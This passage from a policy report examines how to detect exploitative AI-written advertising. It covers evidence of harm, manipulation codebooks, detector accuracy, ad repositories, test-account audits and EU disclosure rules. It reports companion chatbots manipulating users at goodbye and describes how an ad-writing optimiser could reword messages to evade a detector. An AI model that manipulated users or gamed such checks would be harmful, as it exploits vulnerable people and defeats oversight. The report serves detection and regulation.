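Another 1,137 adults read a short exchange with an invented app and rated their reactions out of 100. Their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after "I exist solely for you" and 74 after the chatbot grabbed the user's arm. Willingness to criticise the app to others rose in a similar way. The hint about "one more thing", which had kept people longest, did not detectably raise either measure. A company that used complaints as its guardrail metric would probably keep that message. De Freitas (2026) said in a later talk that curiosity is less likely to make people stay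 if they sense an intention to manipulate them.

These goodbyes resemble advertising in that longer use can bring the apps more revenue from subscriptions, in-app purchases or ads. They also come at a well-chosen moment and work against what the person has just said they want. But they sell nothing directly, take about a minute of most people's time and go to everyone, lonely or not. The experiments used general samples of adults, so they don't show how a lonely person would respond to a companion they had used for several months.

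The same technique would be more serious in a sales chatbot. If a borrower tells a lender's chatbot "I'll think about it", leaving protects them from a bad loan. A reply that keeps them for another 82 seconds might be enough to get them to sign.

### Gaps in the evidence

| Study | Did AI write the message? | Was it aimed at the vulnerability? | Was harm measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockloff and colleagues: gambling offers | Unknown | Unknown; it went to people with betting accounts | Yes, by self-report in a randomised experiment |
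| Gak and colleagues: weight-loss ads | Unlikely; interviews ended in 2021 | Participants believed so | Participants described harm, with no comparison group |
| NEDA: body-focused content and GLP-1 ads | Unknown | Unknown | Respondents described harm, with no randomised comparison |
| Ali and colleagues: Facebook ads | Unlikely; data from 2021–22 | Some advertisers chose older users; nobody measured emotional state | No, only exposure |
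| Sabri and colleagues: TikTok ads | Unknown | Unknown; phone price stood in for income | No, only exposure |
| De Freitas and colleagues: chatbot goodbyes | Yes | It was timed to the goodbye, but not aimed at lonely people | No, only extra time and attitudes to the app |

None of these studies measured harm from an AI-written message aimed at an emotional vulnerability. A regulator can reasonably infer that such messages are risky, because ordinary gambling offers appear to cause harm and AI-written pressure can change behaviour. But the regulator should present this as an inference and would still have to show that a particular campaign harmed people.

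### Exposure that follows interest, and messages that help

People who see a lot of harmful content may see it because they are already unwell. In *The Association of Social Media Use and Eating Behaviour*, a study of seven Belgian girls with anorexia, participants said they came to seek out triggering posts, and algorithms then showed them more. A survey cited in *A Review of Food-Related Social Media and Its Relationship to Body Image* found that 32% of people with an eating disorder followed "detox" accounts, compared with 13% of others. Showing interest in content can also bring more ads. Sabri and colleagues found that liking and sharing videos on TikTok raised the share of ads to as much as 37.6%.

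The review *Navigating the Algorithm* reports that, in studies that followed adolescents over time, social media use predicted later increases in eating disorder symptoms. That order of events slightly strengthens the case that social media use contributes to the symptoms, but the studies can't establish cause, because something else, such as a growing worry about weight, could lead to both.

The gambling experiment is less affected by this problem because everyone in it was already interested in betting. Those who stopped receiving offers reported less harm. Interest and harm can also reinforce each other. Gak and colleagues note that people with eating disorders often value their symptoms, so a click on a diet ad may itself be a symptom. An algorithm that treats the click as a preference will then show the person more of what is making them ill.

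Some messages aimed at a vulnerability do help. *Testing Safer Gambling Video Advertising* (Campbell, Mawby and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of videos meant to encourage safer gambling. The charity GambleAware's video about stigma lowered people's intention to gamble, while many of the gambling companies' own "safer gambling" videos raised it. GambleAware commissioned the trial, which measured intentions rather than actual gambling, but the result suggests that a reviewer can't judge a message by its stated purpose or by the painful subject it raises.

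The same material can also help and harm the same person. *Impact Ambivalence* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2023) found that people with eating disorders used online food content both to sustain the disorder and to support their recovery. They stopped using it when they noticed the harm and returned hoping for the benefit. One of NEDA's respondents said social media had kept them alive, and NEDA opposes removing all content about eating disorders.

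Several of the people Gak and colleagues interviewed believed they were shown diet ads because they had looked for advice on giving up dieting. If a platform's software can't distinguish this advice from diet promotion, using it to block harmful content would also block the advice.

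## Detecting exploitation in the wording of a message

To block diet adverts without also blocking advice on giving up dieting, software has to judge each message by its wording. Researchers and platforms usually build such a detector in five steps:

1. They write a codebook, a document that defines each tactic and gives examples of what counts and what doesn't.
2. Several people label the same messages by hand, without conferring.
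3. The team measures how far the labels agree and rewrites any definition that people read differently.
4. It trains a classifier or instructs an LLM judge. A classifier is a model, often a small one, that the team adjusts until its answers match the human labels. An LLM judge is a general-purpose model that receives the codebook and a message and gives a verdict.
5. The team tests the detector on new messages, preferably from advertisers who were not in the training data.

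### Writing the codebook

A reviewer can borrow many of the definitions. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, chose eight manipulative cues with the help of outside experts, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MentalManip*, list 11 techniques, such as shaming, and five vulnerabilities, such as low self-esteem. In *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot that tries to make friends with its user is using a tactic for retaining customers. A codebook for loan adverts might combine them like this, with invented examples:

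| Tactic | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Induced guilt | "Your children will remember the Christmas they went without." | "Spread the cost of Christmas." |
| False urgency | "Offer ends tonight", when it runs all year | "Offer ends tonight", when it does |
| Threat to self-worth | "Look people in the eye again." | "Combine your debts into one payment." |
| Feigned intimacy | "I've been worried about you", from a sales chatbot | "Hi Sam, your application is ready." |

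The two examples of false urgency have the same wording, so a labeller can't separate them without knowing when the offer really ends.

Longer codebooks are harder to apply. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) used LLMs to sort charity appeals into 41 strategies, and all three models chose the same strategy only 34% of the time. Agreement rose to between 84% and 88% when the models only had to distinguish persuasion from managing the conversation. An expert confirmed 84 of 100 labels and mostly disputed close calls, such as whether a line was an "emotional appeal" or an "empathy appeal", a distinction a regulator rarely needs.

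### Measuring agreement

Suppose two people read 100 adverts, each flags ten as exploitative, and they have six of those in common. They agree on 92 adverts, which sounds excellent, but two people flagging ten adverts each at random would agree on about 82. Researchers therefore use a measure called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

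High raw agreement can mislead when the behaviour being labelled is rare. When Kran and colleagues compared LLM judges with human labellers, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the people on 89% of decisions about sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. But sycophancy was rare, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.27. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports complete agreement between two people on one deceptive sales tactic, because neither found any examples of it.

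For *MentalManip*, 17 students labelled dialogues from film scripts, with three students to each dialogue. Their agreement on whether a dialogue was manipulative had a kappa of 0.596, which Wang and colleagues expected for such a subjective question. The students had more trouble identifying which vulnerability the manipulator was using. At least two named the same vulnerability in only 20.8% of the dialogues where all three agreed about manipulation. That is discouraging for detecting exploitation, since the vulnerability matters most.

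### How well detectors work

Much of the early work looked for persuasion techniques in news. In 2023, teams in SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, tried to find 23 techniques in articles in nine languages. The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of real cases found). The best systems reached about 41% on the English articles. If its precision and recall were equal, a system with that score would miss 59% of real cases and be wrong in 59% of its flags.

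Detectors trained on news do badly on advertising. In *Spotting Persuasion*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) took a model that had done well at the SemEval task and tested it on sentences from Facebook adverts in Australia's 2022 election. It correctly classified 59% of them as persuasive or neutral, but labelling every sentence "persuasive" would have scored about 56%. After training on 493 sentences from the adverts, it scored 82%. The test had only 165 sentences, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a few hundred labelled loan adverts would help the lender's reviewer more than a large collection of news. However, these scores are for detecting persuasion, which is much easier to label than exploitation and is present in most adverts.

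On the film dialogues, the best model was right 77% of the time, while labelling every dialogue manipulative would have been right 69% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo, working without examples, scored only 66%. It wrongly flagged 312 of 899 harmless dialogues, and Wang and colleagues noticed that it tended to mistake swearing for manipulation. Swearing would not help it detect an advert like message B, which is polite.

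These models are old, and the data has since improved. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) uses conversations from reality shows, and *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) uses 5,000 dialogues from web videos, which sound more like ordinary speech than film scripts do. But conversations are still a poor stand-in for messages a company writes to thousands of strangers.

LLM judges do well on clear cases. Kran and colleagues used 660 prompts to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour in chatbots, and three LLM judges agreed with human labellers at an overall kappa of 0.70 to 0.75. Agreement was highest on plainly harmful answers, but kappa was below 0.5 on whether a chatbot favoured its maker's own products. Gemini also rated its own family of models more leniently than the other judges did. An auditor should therefore avoid using a company's model to judge that company's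 messages.

Akbulut and colleagues found that their judge was 94.8% accurate on clear examples of the eight cues, but only 57.3% accurate on a set of harder cases. People also found these cases difficult. On a small sample of them, experts barely agreed with the judge (0.15 on a scale similar to kappa) and did not agree with untrained labellers at all (−0.05). A vendor who advertises 95% accuracy should have to say whether the figure comes from clear or hard examples. Akbulut and colleagues checked the judge only on conversations about public policy, so its accuracy on loan adverts is unknown.

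Finding a manipulative tactic in a message doesn't show that it worked. In the same research, people were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it attacked other groups. These are only correlations, but they are a reason to treat a count of manipulative cues as evidence of what the sender tried, and to look elsewhere for evidence of harm.

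Omissions are especially hard to detect. Message B's worst feature, for example, may be the interest rate it leaves out. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) tested an AI agent that looks for manipulative design. The agent scored an F1 of 93% on unnecessary extra steps, which are visible, and 55% on hidden information. Its explanations were nearly always sound, so a reviewer who read only those would overrate the agent.

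Some platforms already run detectors on adverts. *RAVEN* (2025) describes one that reviews video ads. The small models it was compared with found 65% of vulgar content but only 53% of exaggerated marketing claims. None of these detectors checks whether an advert exploits an emotional vulnerability, so a regulator who wants a detector that does will have to commission labelled examples.

### A million advertisements

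Suppose a platform carries a million adverts, of which 1% are exploitative. Its detector catches 90% of those and correctly clears 95% of the rest, which would be better than most of the results above.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Acceptable | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| All adverts | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flagged adverts, or about 15%, are exploitative. The detector classifies about 95% of all adverts correctly, but software that flagged nothing would classify about 99% correctly, so accuracy is the wrong figure to ask for.

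Similarly, when Wang and colleagues were collecting their dialogues, GPT-4 flagged 1,378 as manipulative, but the researchers read them and judged that only 464 were.

For human review, 15% is useful because these 58,500 adverts include 9,000 exploitative ones, compared with 585 in a random sample of the same size. At two minutes each, checking them all would take 1,950 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. A detector that marks the offending passage makes each check quicker. *Complementing Text Based Moderation with Multimodal Grounding* (2026) describes one for fraudulent short videos. In 41% of the errors examined, it had only misjudged where the offending clip began or ended, so a reviewer would still have been looking at the right part of the video.

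Reviewers also make mistakes. If they misjudge 10% of the exploitative adverts flagged and 10% of the acceptable ones, they will uphold 8,100 correct flags and 4,950 wrong ones. About 38% of the adverts they remove will then be acceptable, so advertisers need a way to appeal.

Automatic blocking would be much worse because it would remove 49,500 acceptable adverts, more than five for every exploitative one removed. Many of them would probably be from debt charities, bereavement services and addiction clinics, which write about the shame and grief their clients feel. For nine in ten blocked adverts to be exploitative, the detector would have to let through 99.9% of acceptable adverts instead of 95%.

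A platform can also raise the share of flags that are correct by focusing on categories where exploitation is more common. If 10% of adverts for high-cost loans were exploitative, two-thirds of the same detector's flags in that category would be correct. Automatic blocking makes more sense for narrow rules that software can check against a record, such as a ban on countdowns that restart whenever they reach zero.

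### Why it matters little whether AI wrote the text

Software that estimates whether AI wrote a text does not measure whether the text is exploitative. The lender's LLM wrote message B, but a copywriter could have written the same words, and they would have been just as hard on the reader. An LLM could also have written message A. As more advertisers use the writing tools that platforms provide, AI authorship becomes a weaker sign that an advert is exploitative.

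It is also hard to tell from the text alone whether AI wrote a message. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that neither people nor software could distinguish AI-written fake product reviews from real ones. Even when people know that AI made an advert, some still choose it, as 29.4% of participants did in Meguellati and colleagues' experiment with phone adverts.

European law provides for machine-readable marks, which make authorship easier to establish. A mark can be a label in a file's data, or a watermark, which is a pattern in the choice of words that software can recognise. An auditor could use an intact mark to identify which company's model wrote an advert, and so whom to ask for the instructions behind it. But copying the words into a new file removes the label, and rewriting them weakens the watermark. Short messages are also a problem, since a watermark is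 a statistical pattern and Message B, at 19 words, offers very little text to find one in. A missing mark therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the advert.

### The same sentence, different readers

A good detector would probably flag message B for playing on shame and encouraging secrecy, and would give it the same score regardless of who sent it or who read it. But a free debt-advice service could print the same 19 words on a leaflet, where "Nobody has to know" would be a promise of confidentiality. A reader with no debts would ignore the message, whoever sent it. It could be exploitative if the lender sent it to someone who is ashamed, awake at two in the morning and about to replace a cheaper debt with the lender's loan.

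A message's wording helps a reviewer answer two of the four questions. It can suggest that the sender fitted the message to a weakness, and it can show whether the message makes resistance harder. Reviewers need the lender's accounts and evidence about recipients to establish what the sender knew about the recipient and whether the loan is against that person's interest.

Giving an LLM judge more context has so far helped less than one might hope. In *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation*, Chen and Eger (2026) had people read emotional arguments together with the circumstances behind them and rate whether the emotion suited the situation, whether its strength matched the evidence, and whether the appeal was socially acceptable. In some cases, they used LLMs to change only the circumstances, for example by replacing a United Nations report with an anonymous tweet.

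People did not automatically rate stronger appeals lower. Their overall judgments were most closely tied to whether the strength of the appeal matched the evidence and whether the appeal was acceptable. This is consistent with how a frightening but accurate health warning would be judged. Two recent LLMs, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, were given the same circumstances, but their ratings correlated only weakly with the human ones. The arguments came from political and everyday debates, so an LLM judge might do better when given a lender's targeting rules and interest rates, but that would need testing.

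### Rewording and drift

A detector can also become less accurate because advertisers adapt to it. Suppose the lender's writing system gains a point for each predicted click and loses points whenever the detector flags a message. It can avoid the penalty by dropping the appeal to shame, but then it gets fewer predicted clicks. It scores higher if it keeps the appeal and uses wording the detector doesn't recognise. For example, "Leave your phone face up at dinner again" mentions neither debt nor shame, but someone who hides calls from creditors will understand it.

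After Williams and colleagues filtered a chatbot's training data, the chatbot learned a subtler way to mislead customers. No published study seems to have trained an advertising model against a detector of exploitation.

The closest test involves adverts hidden in chatbot answers. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, trained several detectors on one set of adverts, then tried to evade them by telling newer LLMs to insert the same products more subtly and avoid certain telltale phrases. One small detector caught 94% of the original adverts but only 63% of the new ones that slipped in a factual recommendation. The best detector, which labels each word instead of whole sentences, still caught 99%.

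Rewording an advert doesn't always hide it from detectors, and emotional adverts were usually easier to catch than factual ones. But Heineking and colleagues wrote their evasive instructions by hand, whereas an optimiser could try thousands of phrasings. Their detectors could also look for a product name. Qiu and Mei point out that research on detecting adverts in AI answers has concentrated on inserted text, and that slanted framing is much harder to identify. Detecting slanted framing requires comparing the answer with what the model would have written without the commercial influence, which usually only the provider can generate.

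The decline in a detector's performance can be hard to see in the number of adverts it flags. If rewording cut its catch rate from 90% to 60%, flags from the million adverts would fall by only about 5%, from 58,500 to 55,500. A manager might think the adverts were improving, when the number of exploitative adverts getting through had risen from 1,000 to 4,000.

To detect the change, the platform could draw a random sample of adverts each month, including ones the detector had cleared, and have people label them without seeing the detector's results. Among 10,000 cleared adverts, they would find about 11 exploitative ones before the decline and about 42 after it. The review process in *RAVEN* includes a similar check, in which people examine random samples of published adverts to find missed violations and new types of violation. The developers use the results to update the model.

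Labelling 10,000 adverts a month is expensive, so a platform might sample more heavily from adverts for loans, gambling and weight loss, and from the versions that sell best in tests. It could also keep a second detector whose results are never used to train the system that writes the adverts. If the first detector began flagging far fewer adverts while the second flagged about as many as before, the writing system would probably have learned to evade the first.

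## Detecting exploitation in who receives a message

A detector would give message B the same score whether it reached people who are ashamed of their debts or people who have none. To tell those cases apart, a reviewer has to find out who saw the message. They can search an ad repository (a public archive of the ads a platform has shown), run test accounts that imitate users, collect ads that real users donate, or demand records from the company.

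| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ad repository | The wording, the dates, the audience the advertiser asked for and roughly how many people saw the ad | The recipients' circumstances, and why the platform chose them |
| Test accounts | How the ads change when one kind of behaviour changes | How the platform treats people it has known for years, and whether anyone was harmed |
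| Donated ads | What real people saw and, if they answer questions, how they were feeling | People who don't volunteer, and ads the software can't record |
| Company records | The inferences, the tests and the decisions | Anything the company never recorded |

### Ad repositories and one-to-one messages

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms and search engines that carry ads to keep a repository of those ads. Each ad must stay in it until a year after the platform last showed the ad, and the entry can't include personal data about the people who saw it (*Art. 39 DSA*, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman).

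*Stress Testing Advertising Repositories* (2026), by the Austrian research institute ÖIAT, found that none of the ad repositories run by Meta, TikTok, Google and Snapchat fully met the rules. Users could search Google's only by advertiser or web address, and Snapchat's only by the advertiser's exact username. Most of the ads testers saw in Snapchat's feed were missing from its repository. On all four platforms, advertisers enter the payer's name themselves. In December 2025, TikTok promised the European Commission that it would add fuller ad content, targeting details and better search within a year, but ÖIAT found none of these in place by April 2026.

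Even a repository that followed every rule would make AI-written campaigns hard to study. Suppose the lender has an LLM write 5,000 versions of message B and each reaches 40 people, for a total of 200,000. TikTok and Google report reach in bands such as 0 to 1,000, so a researcher adding up the entries would learn only that the total was at most five million. The researcher would also have to find every version, and a search for "debt" would miss any that don't use the word.

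The description of the audience is just as vague. Google discloses whether an advertiser used demographics, location or "context signals", which include search terms, but not which demographics, locations or signals. Meta gives more detail, but El Fraihi and colleagues point out that its automated system treats the advertiser's chosen audience as a suggestion. An entry could truthfully describe the audience as adults aged 25 to 65 while the algorithm showed the ad mostly to those who look up missed payments at night.

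ChatGPT has until the end of December 2026 to meet the DSA's advertising transparency duties (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*), which include an ad archive (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining VLOSE*). The archive will have to cover an ad's content, payer, dates, targeting and reach, but not the chat that prompted it. A public archive probably shouldn't include the chat, because publishing it would expose the person who wrote it.

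Other gaps are easier to fix. The Commission has been collecting evidence for technical guidelines on repositories, with a deadline of 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026). Its new pilot repository for political ads also collects more information, including the sponsor's spending and the source of the money (The Brussels Times, *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect*, 2026). A repository for commercial ads could group AI-written ads by the instructions that produced them, and list the number of versions and their combined reach.

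### What transparency rules have failed to reveal

On 29 October 2026, the Commission published the consultancy AWO's 570-page study of the whole online advertising market. According to Dachwitz (2026), in *Bei Online-Werbung versagt die europäische Tech-Regulierung*, the study covers the exploitation of vulnerable people, including risks to adolescents and people with addictions. AWO traces most of the harms it describes to the market's dependence on personal data.

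The European Commission's *Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks* (2026) concludes that the DSA has "so far failed to increase transparency" about whether large platforms' safeguards against harmful advertising are effective. A regulator can look up message B in a repository, but can't learn how many similar ads the platform's checks caught or missed.

Platforms publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes these documents as long, legalistic and often hard to understand. Scott and Jahangir have built a searchable library of them, but they are difficult to compare, even for a specialist. In *DSA Audits*, Annabell looked at eight audit reports on how platforms let influencers disclose paid content, and found that the auditors used different methods,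 measured different things and disagreed about what counted as compliance.

On 3 December 2026, the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta had not properly assessed the likelihood or severity of harm from scam ads, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* (2026). The Commission found that millions of deceptive ads had received billions of views in the EU. Those totals show the size of the problem, but a regulator concerned with vulnerability would also need to know whether some people saw far more of the ads than others.

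After seeing AWO's preliminary findings, the technology trade association CCIA Europe (2025) objected that the study concentrated on companies covered by particular EU laws and neglected the benefits of personalised ads to small businesses and consumers. It cited a survey in which more than half of EU consumers preferred ads relevant to them. These benefits may be real, but they don't affect whether the safeguards work. Platforms could address doubts about the safeguards by publishing how often their checks fail.

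### Test accounts

Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, used test accounts to find out whether TikTok profiles minors for advertising:

1. They created pairs of accounts with the same gender, location and interest but different ages. One user in each pair was supposedly 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21.
2. For a day, software searched for videos on the account's interest, such as beauty or fitness, and watched, liked and bookmarked them.
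3. For ten days in December 2025, each account went through its feed for an hour a day, watching videos that matched its interest and skipping the rest.
4. A model labelled every video by type of advertising and topic, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

The six accounts in the final analysis saw 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained some form of advertising. The minors saw only 28 ads that TikTok had been paid to show, and these didn't consistently match their interests, but promotional videos from brands and creators did. The minor interested in fitness saw 45 such videos, of which 89% were about fitness, compared with 5% of those shown to the other minors. Only one of the 45 was labelled. Unlabelled promotions don't appear in TikTok's repository, so a researcher relying on it would have missed nearly all of the 45.

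An auditor could use the same method on the lender without requiring any real person to disclose a debt. Half the accounts would read about missed payments after midnight, and the other half would read about gardening. If the accounts are otherwise identical, any difference in their ads must come from their behaviour or from chance.

A test account imitates the auditor's idea of a person in distress. It has no history of bounced payments, no bereaved friends and no purchases for shops to report to the platform. Solarova and colleagues add that platforms may treat new accounts with a single interest differently from established users, and may ban accounts they recognise as automated. A test account also can't take out a loan, so it can't show that anyone was harmed.

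### How many accounts an audit needs

In an invented audit, accounts imitating people in distress see exploitative ads in 6% of 2,000 views, and control accounts see them in 3% of 2,000. If every view were independent, the auditor would calculate

*z* = (0.06 − 0.03) / √(0.045 × 0.955 × 2 / 2,000) ≈ 4.6

where 0.045 is the rate across both groups. The gap is 4.6 times what chance typically produces, far above the usual threshold of 1.96.

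Views from the same account are not independent, because a platform that has shown an account one loan ad is likely to show it another. Feeds can also drift from the topic an account was meant to follow. Solarova and colleagues had to drop a pair of accounts meant to follow politics because much of the content in their feeds was AI-generated satire or Pakistani politics.

Suppose each group has 20 accounts with 100 views each, and the correlation between views from the same account is 0.05. The auditor then has to multiply the variance by

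1 + (views per account − 1) × correlation = 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95

The 2,000 views in each group now contain about as much information as 336 independent ones. Dividing 4.6 by the square root of 5.95 brings *z* down to about 1.9, just short of the threshold, so the result is a reason to investigate further rather than the overwhelming evidence it first appeared to be.

| Accounts in each group | Views per account | Views in each group | *z* |
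|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 3.3 |

The number of accounts matters more than the number of views. Doubling the views from the same 20 accounts hardly helps, and even unlimited views would leave *z* at about 2. Spreading the original 2,000 views over 100 accounts raises *z* to 3.3, although creating 100 believable accounts is harder than leaving 20 running for longer. An auditor who doesn't know the correlation can calculate a separate rate for each account and compare the two sets of rates.

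The TikTok audit has this weakness. It used one account for each combination of age and interest but tested significance as if each ad were independent. Among the paid ads shown to adults, 19% of those seen by the fitness account were about fitness, compared with 9% for the other adults. The *z* for that difference is about 3.3, but it would fall to 0.9 with a correlation of 0.05. For promotional videos shown to minors, the gap of 89% to 5% would still have a *z* of about 6 after the same correction. These figures are rough because there were too few accounts to estimate the actual correlation, but the finding about promotional videos is clearly much stronger than the one about paid ads.

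Labelling errors weaken an audit too. If the auditor used the detector from the million-ad example, which catches 90% of exploitative ads and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the two groups' rates would appear to be 10.1% and 7.6%. Even before the correction for repeated views, *z* would fall from 4.6 to 2.8. People should therefore label the ads by hand, without knowing which account saw them.

### Audits of delivery skew

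An auditor can also buy ads and see whom the platform shows them to. The auditor keeps the audience, budget, bid and schedule the same, changes only the content and compares the people reached. Any difference beyond chance comes from how the platform handled the content.

Muhammad Ali and colleagues used this method on Facebook in 2019. Their bodybuilding ads reached an audience that was more than 80% male, as Corpus and Koenecke (2026) recount in *Into the Unknown*. The skew persisted when they made the pictures almost transparent, so that software could process them but people couldn't see them. Since viewers couldn't have been reacting to the pictures, this suggests that the algorithm's predictions caused the skew.

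Later audits found similar patterns in ads for jobs and colleges. Corpus and Koenecke worked with an American state agency whose Google ads offered help to small businesses, and found that Google had shown some of the ads disproportionately to men. They reduced the skew while limiting the extra cost by splitting the budget so that the ads were targeted using Google's gender labels but still included people whose gender Google couldn't infer.

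In the lender's case, an auditor would run messages A and B with identical settings. The two would probably reach somewhat different audiences, since El Fraihi and colleagues found that wording alone can shift delivery. But platforms report the audience's age and gender, not its distress. In the United States, Meta adjusts the delivery of credit ads so that the audience resembles eligible users in age, gender and race. Message B's audience could match eligible users on all three and still consist mostly of people who are behind on their rent.

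Ali and colleagues faced a similar problem because Facebook didn't report race. They used public voter records to build an audience with Black users in some regions and white users in others, then worked out race from Facebook's regional figures. To rule out differences between the regions, they repeated the test with the regions swapped. An auditor could do the same with people in debt, but no public record shows who is ashamed of their debt, and uploading a debt charity's client list would reveal its clients to the platform.

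A skewed audience doesn't by itself show that the platform inferred a weakness. Corpus and Koenecke list competition between advertisers as another cause. In one earlier study, ads for science and technology jobs reached more men because women cost more to reach. If other companies avoid people in debt, those people may be cheap to reach, so message B could reach them for that reason alone. The effect on them would be the same, but a reviewer would need the platform's records to tell whether anyone had inferred a vulnerability.

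### Donated ads

In data donation, volunteers let researchers collect the ads they see, usually through a browser extension, an app or screenshots. Ali and colleagues' 2023 study of 132 Facebook users used this method. It is the only way to link the ads people actually see to their circumstances without help from the company showing them. If the volunteers also fill in a questionnaire about money or mood, researchers can compare the ads seen by people who are struggling with those seen by everyone else.

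Browser extensions miss ads inside phone apps, where much advertising appears. ChatGPT users could donate their ad history instead. Donating the conversations as well would make it easier to see what prompted an ad, but might reveal other people's secrets along with the volunteer's. Researchers could ask volunteers to delete anything they don't want to share, but that might remove the passages the researchers most need.

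### Records that would settle a case

None of these outside methods shows what the lender or the platform knew. Four kinds of internal record would.

1. **Inferred attributes.** The reviewer needs the labels and scores of people who received message B, and of similar people who didn't. A harmless name such as "segment 4471" settles nothing, so they should also ask which signals put people in the segment.
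2. **Variants.** These include rejected drafts and the instructions given to the model. If the lender had a version that stated the interest rate and dropped it, the omission was probably deliberate.
3. **Test results by subgroup.** In the lender's test, 5% of the audience produced 18% of message B's clicks. If the lender saw that breakdown, it knew whom the message worked on. If it never looked, the reviewer can ask for the raw data and do the calculation.
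4. **Reasons for choosing the winner.** These might be in an email or the notes of a meeting. If software made the choice, the reviewer needs the goal the lender set for it and any guardrail metric.

The lender and the platform each hold some of these records. The ICO says an organisation remains responsible when it lets an AI agent run a campaign, so neither can blame the software. The regulator also expects organisations to have evidence about their suppliers' data and controls, and not to rely on labels or contracts alone, so a lender needs more than a contract promising "responsible targeting".

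Outside researchers can ask the largest platforms for some data under the DSA. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which reports a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, describes this access as helpful but imperfect. A regulator will usually have to demand the records itself, and should first order the company to preserve them.

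### Finding distressed people without exposing them

An auditor can't show that message B went mainly to people in distress without knowing who was in distress. That information is sensitive, and European law protects it especially strictly when it concerns depression or another health condition. EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the EU's data protection authorities, say that online platforms may not use health data to show ads based on profiling, even if they have a lawful ground for processing it. A platform that obeys may therefore have no record of who was in distress for an auditor to check, although its algorithm can still find the same people through their clicks.

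Buying the missing labels from data brokers would be a poor solution. Corpus and Koenecke cite research in which brokers' demographic labels were less accurate than a coin toss. They also note that people whom Google can't classify tend to have little online history, which is associated with being poorer. An audit of financial distress that left them out could miss many of the people it was meant to find.

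Asking volunteers about their own circumstances is the most respectful approach, because they decide what to reveal, but it is hard to recruit enough vulnerable people this way. If 5% of people are in financial distress, a general sample of 132 would include about seven of them. Debt charities could help recruit more, but people who have sought help may differ from those who haven't. Volunteers who know their ads are being recorded may also be more careful about what they search for.

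Aggregate reports don't identify individuals, but they can hide a large effect. Suppose 10% of people in one district and 4% in another are in distress, and message B is three times as likely to reach someone in distress as anyone else. Its overall reach would be only 11% higher in the first district, a gap that could easily have another cause. Platforms may also withhold figures for very small groups to protect privacy, so a version seen by 40 people could be missing from the report. To avoid this, the platform would need to combine the figures for all versions that make the same appeal.

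A secure third party, such as a national statistics office, could get a more precise answer. A debt charity would give it coded identifiers for 1,000 clients who had agreed to take part. The third party would mix these with 49,000 other people's identifiers and ask the platform which of the 50,000 had received message B. The platform wouldn't learn who the clients were, and the charity wouldn't see anyone's ads. The regulator would receive only the percentage of each group that had received the message. If those figures were 12% for the clients and 4% for the others, the regulator would have strong evidence of unequal delivery.

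This approach still requires the clients' consent, a lawful basis for using the other people's data and a platform that supplies complete records. A breach could expose the debts of people who had told almost nobody about them, so the third party should delete the identifiers as soon as it has the result. A regulator should probably save this approach for campaigns in which test accounts or volunteers have already revealed a difference.

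## What labels and warnings achieve

Unlike an audit, a label can reach a borrower before they sign anything. But "transparency" can mean four different disclosures, and a company may have to make one of them without having to make the others. The table lists the main European rules and shows what someone reading message B would learn from them if the lender advertised in, say, Ireland.

| Disclosure | Main rule | Who must provide it | What the reader of message B learns |
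|---|---|---|---|
| This is advertising | Digital Services Act (DSA), Article 26 | The platform | That it is an ad, and who is behind it |
| AI made this | AI Act, Article 50(2) and (4) | The AI provider, and sometimes the advertiser | Nothing, without special software |
| This was chosen for you, on these grounds | DSA, Article 26 | The platform | Perhaps "interested in personal finance" |
| You are talking to a machine | AI Act, Article 50(1) | The chatbot's provider | Nothing, unless they go on to chat with the lender's bot |

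Under Article 26 of the DSA, an online platform must make each ad recognisable as an ad and name the company being promoted and, if different, whoever paid. Users must also be able to find "meaningful information" about the main parameters that determined who would see the ad. "Interested in personal finance" would be true of message B's audience, but few readers would guess from it that software had picked them out because of their late-night searches. Under European rules on political ads, advertisers who use personal data to target people must also explain the logic behind the selection (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*).

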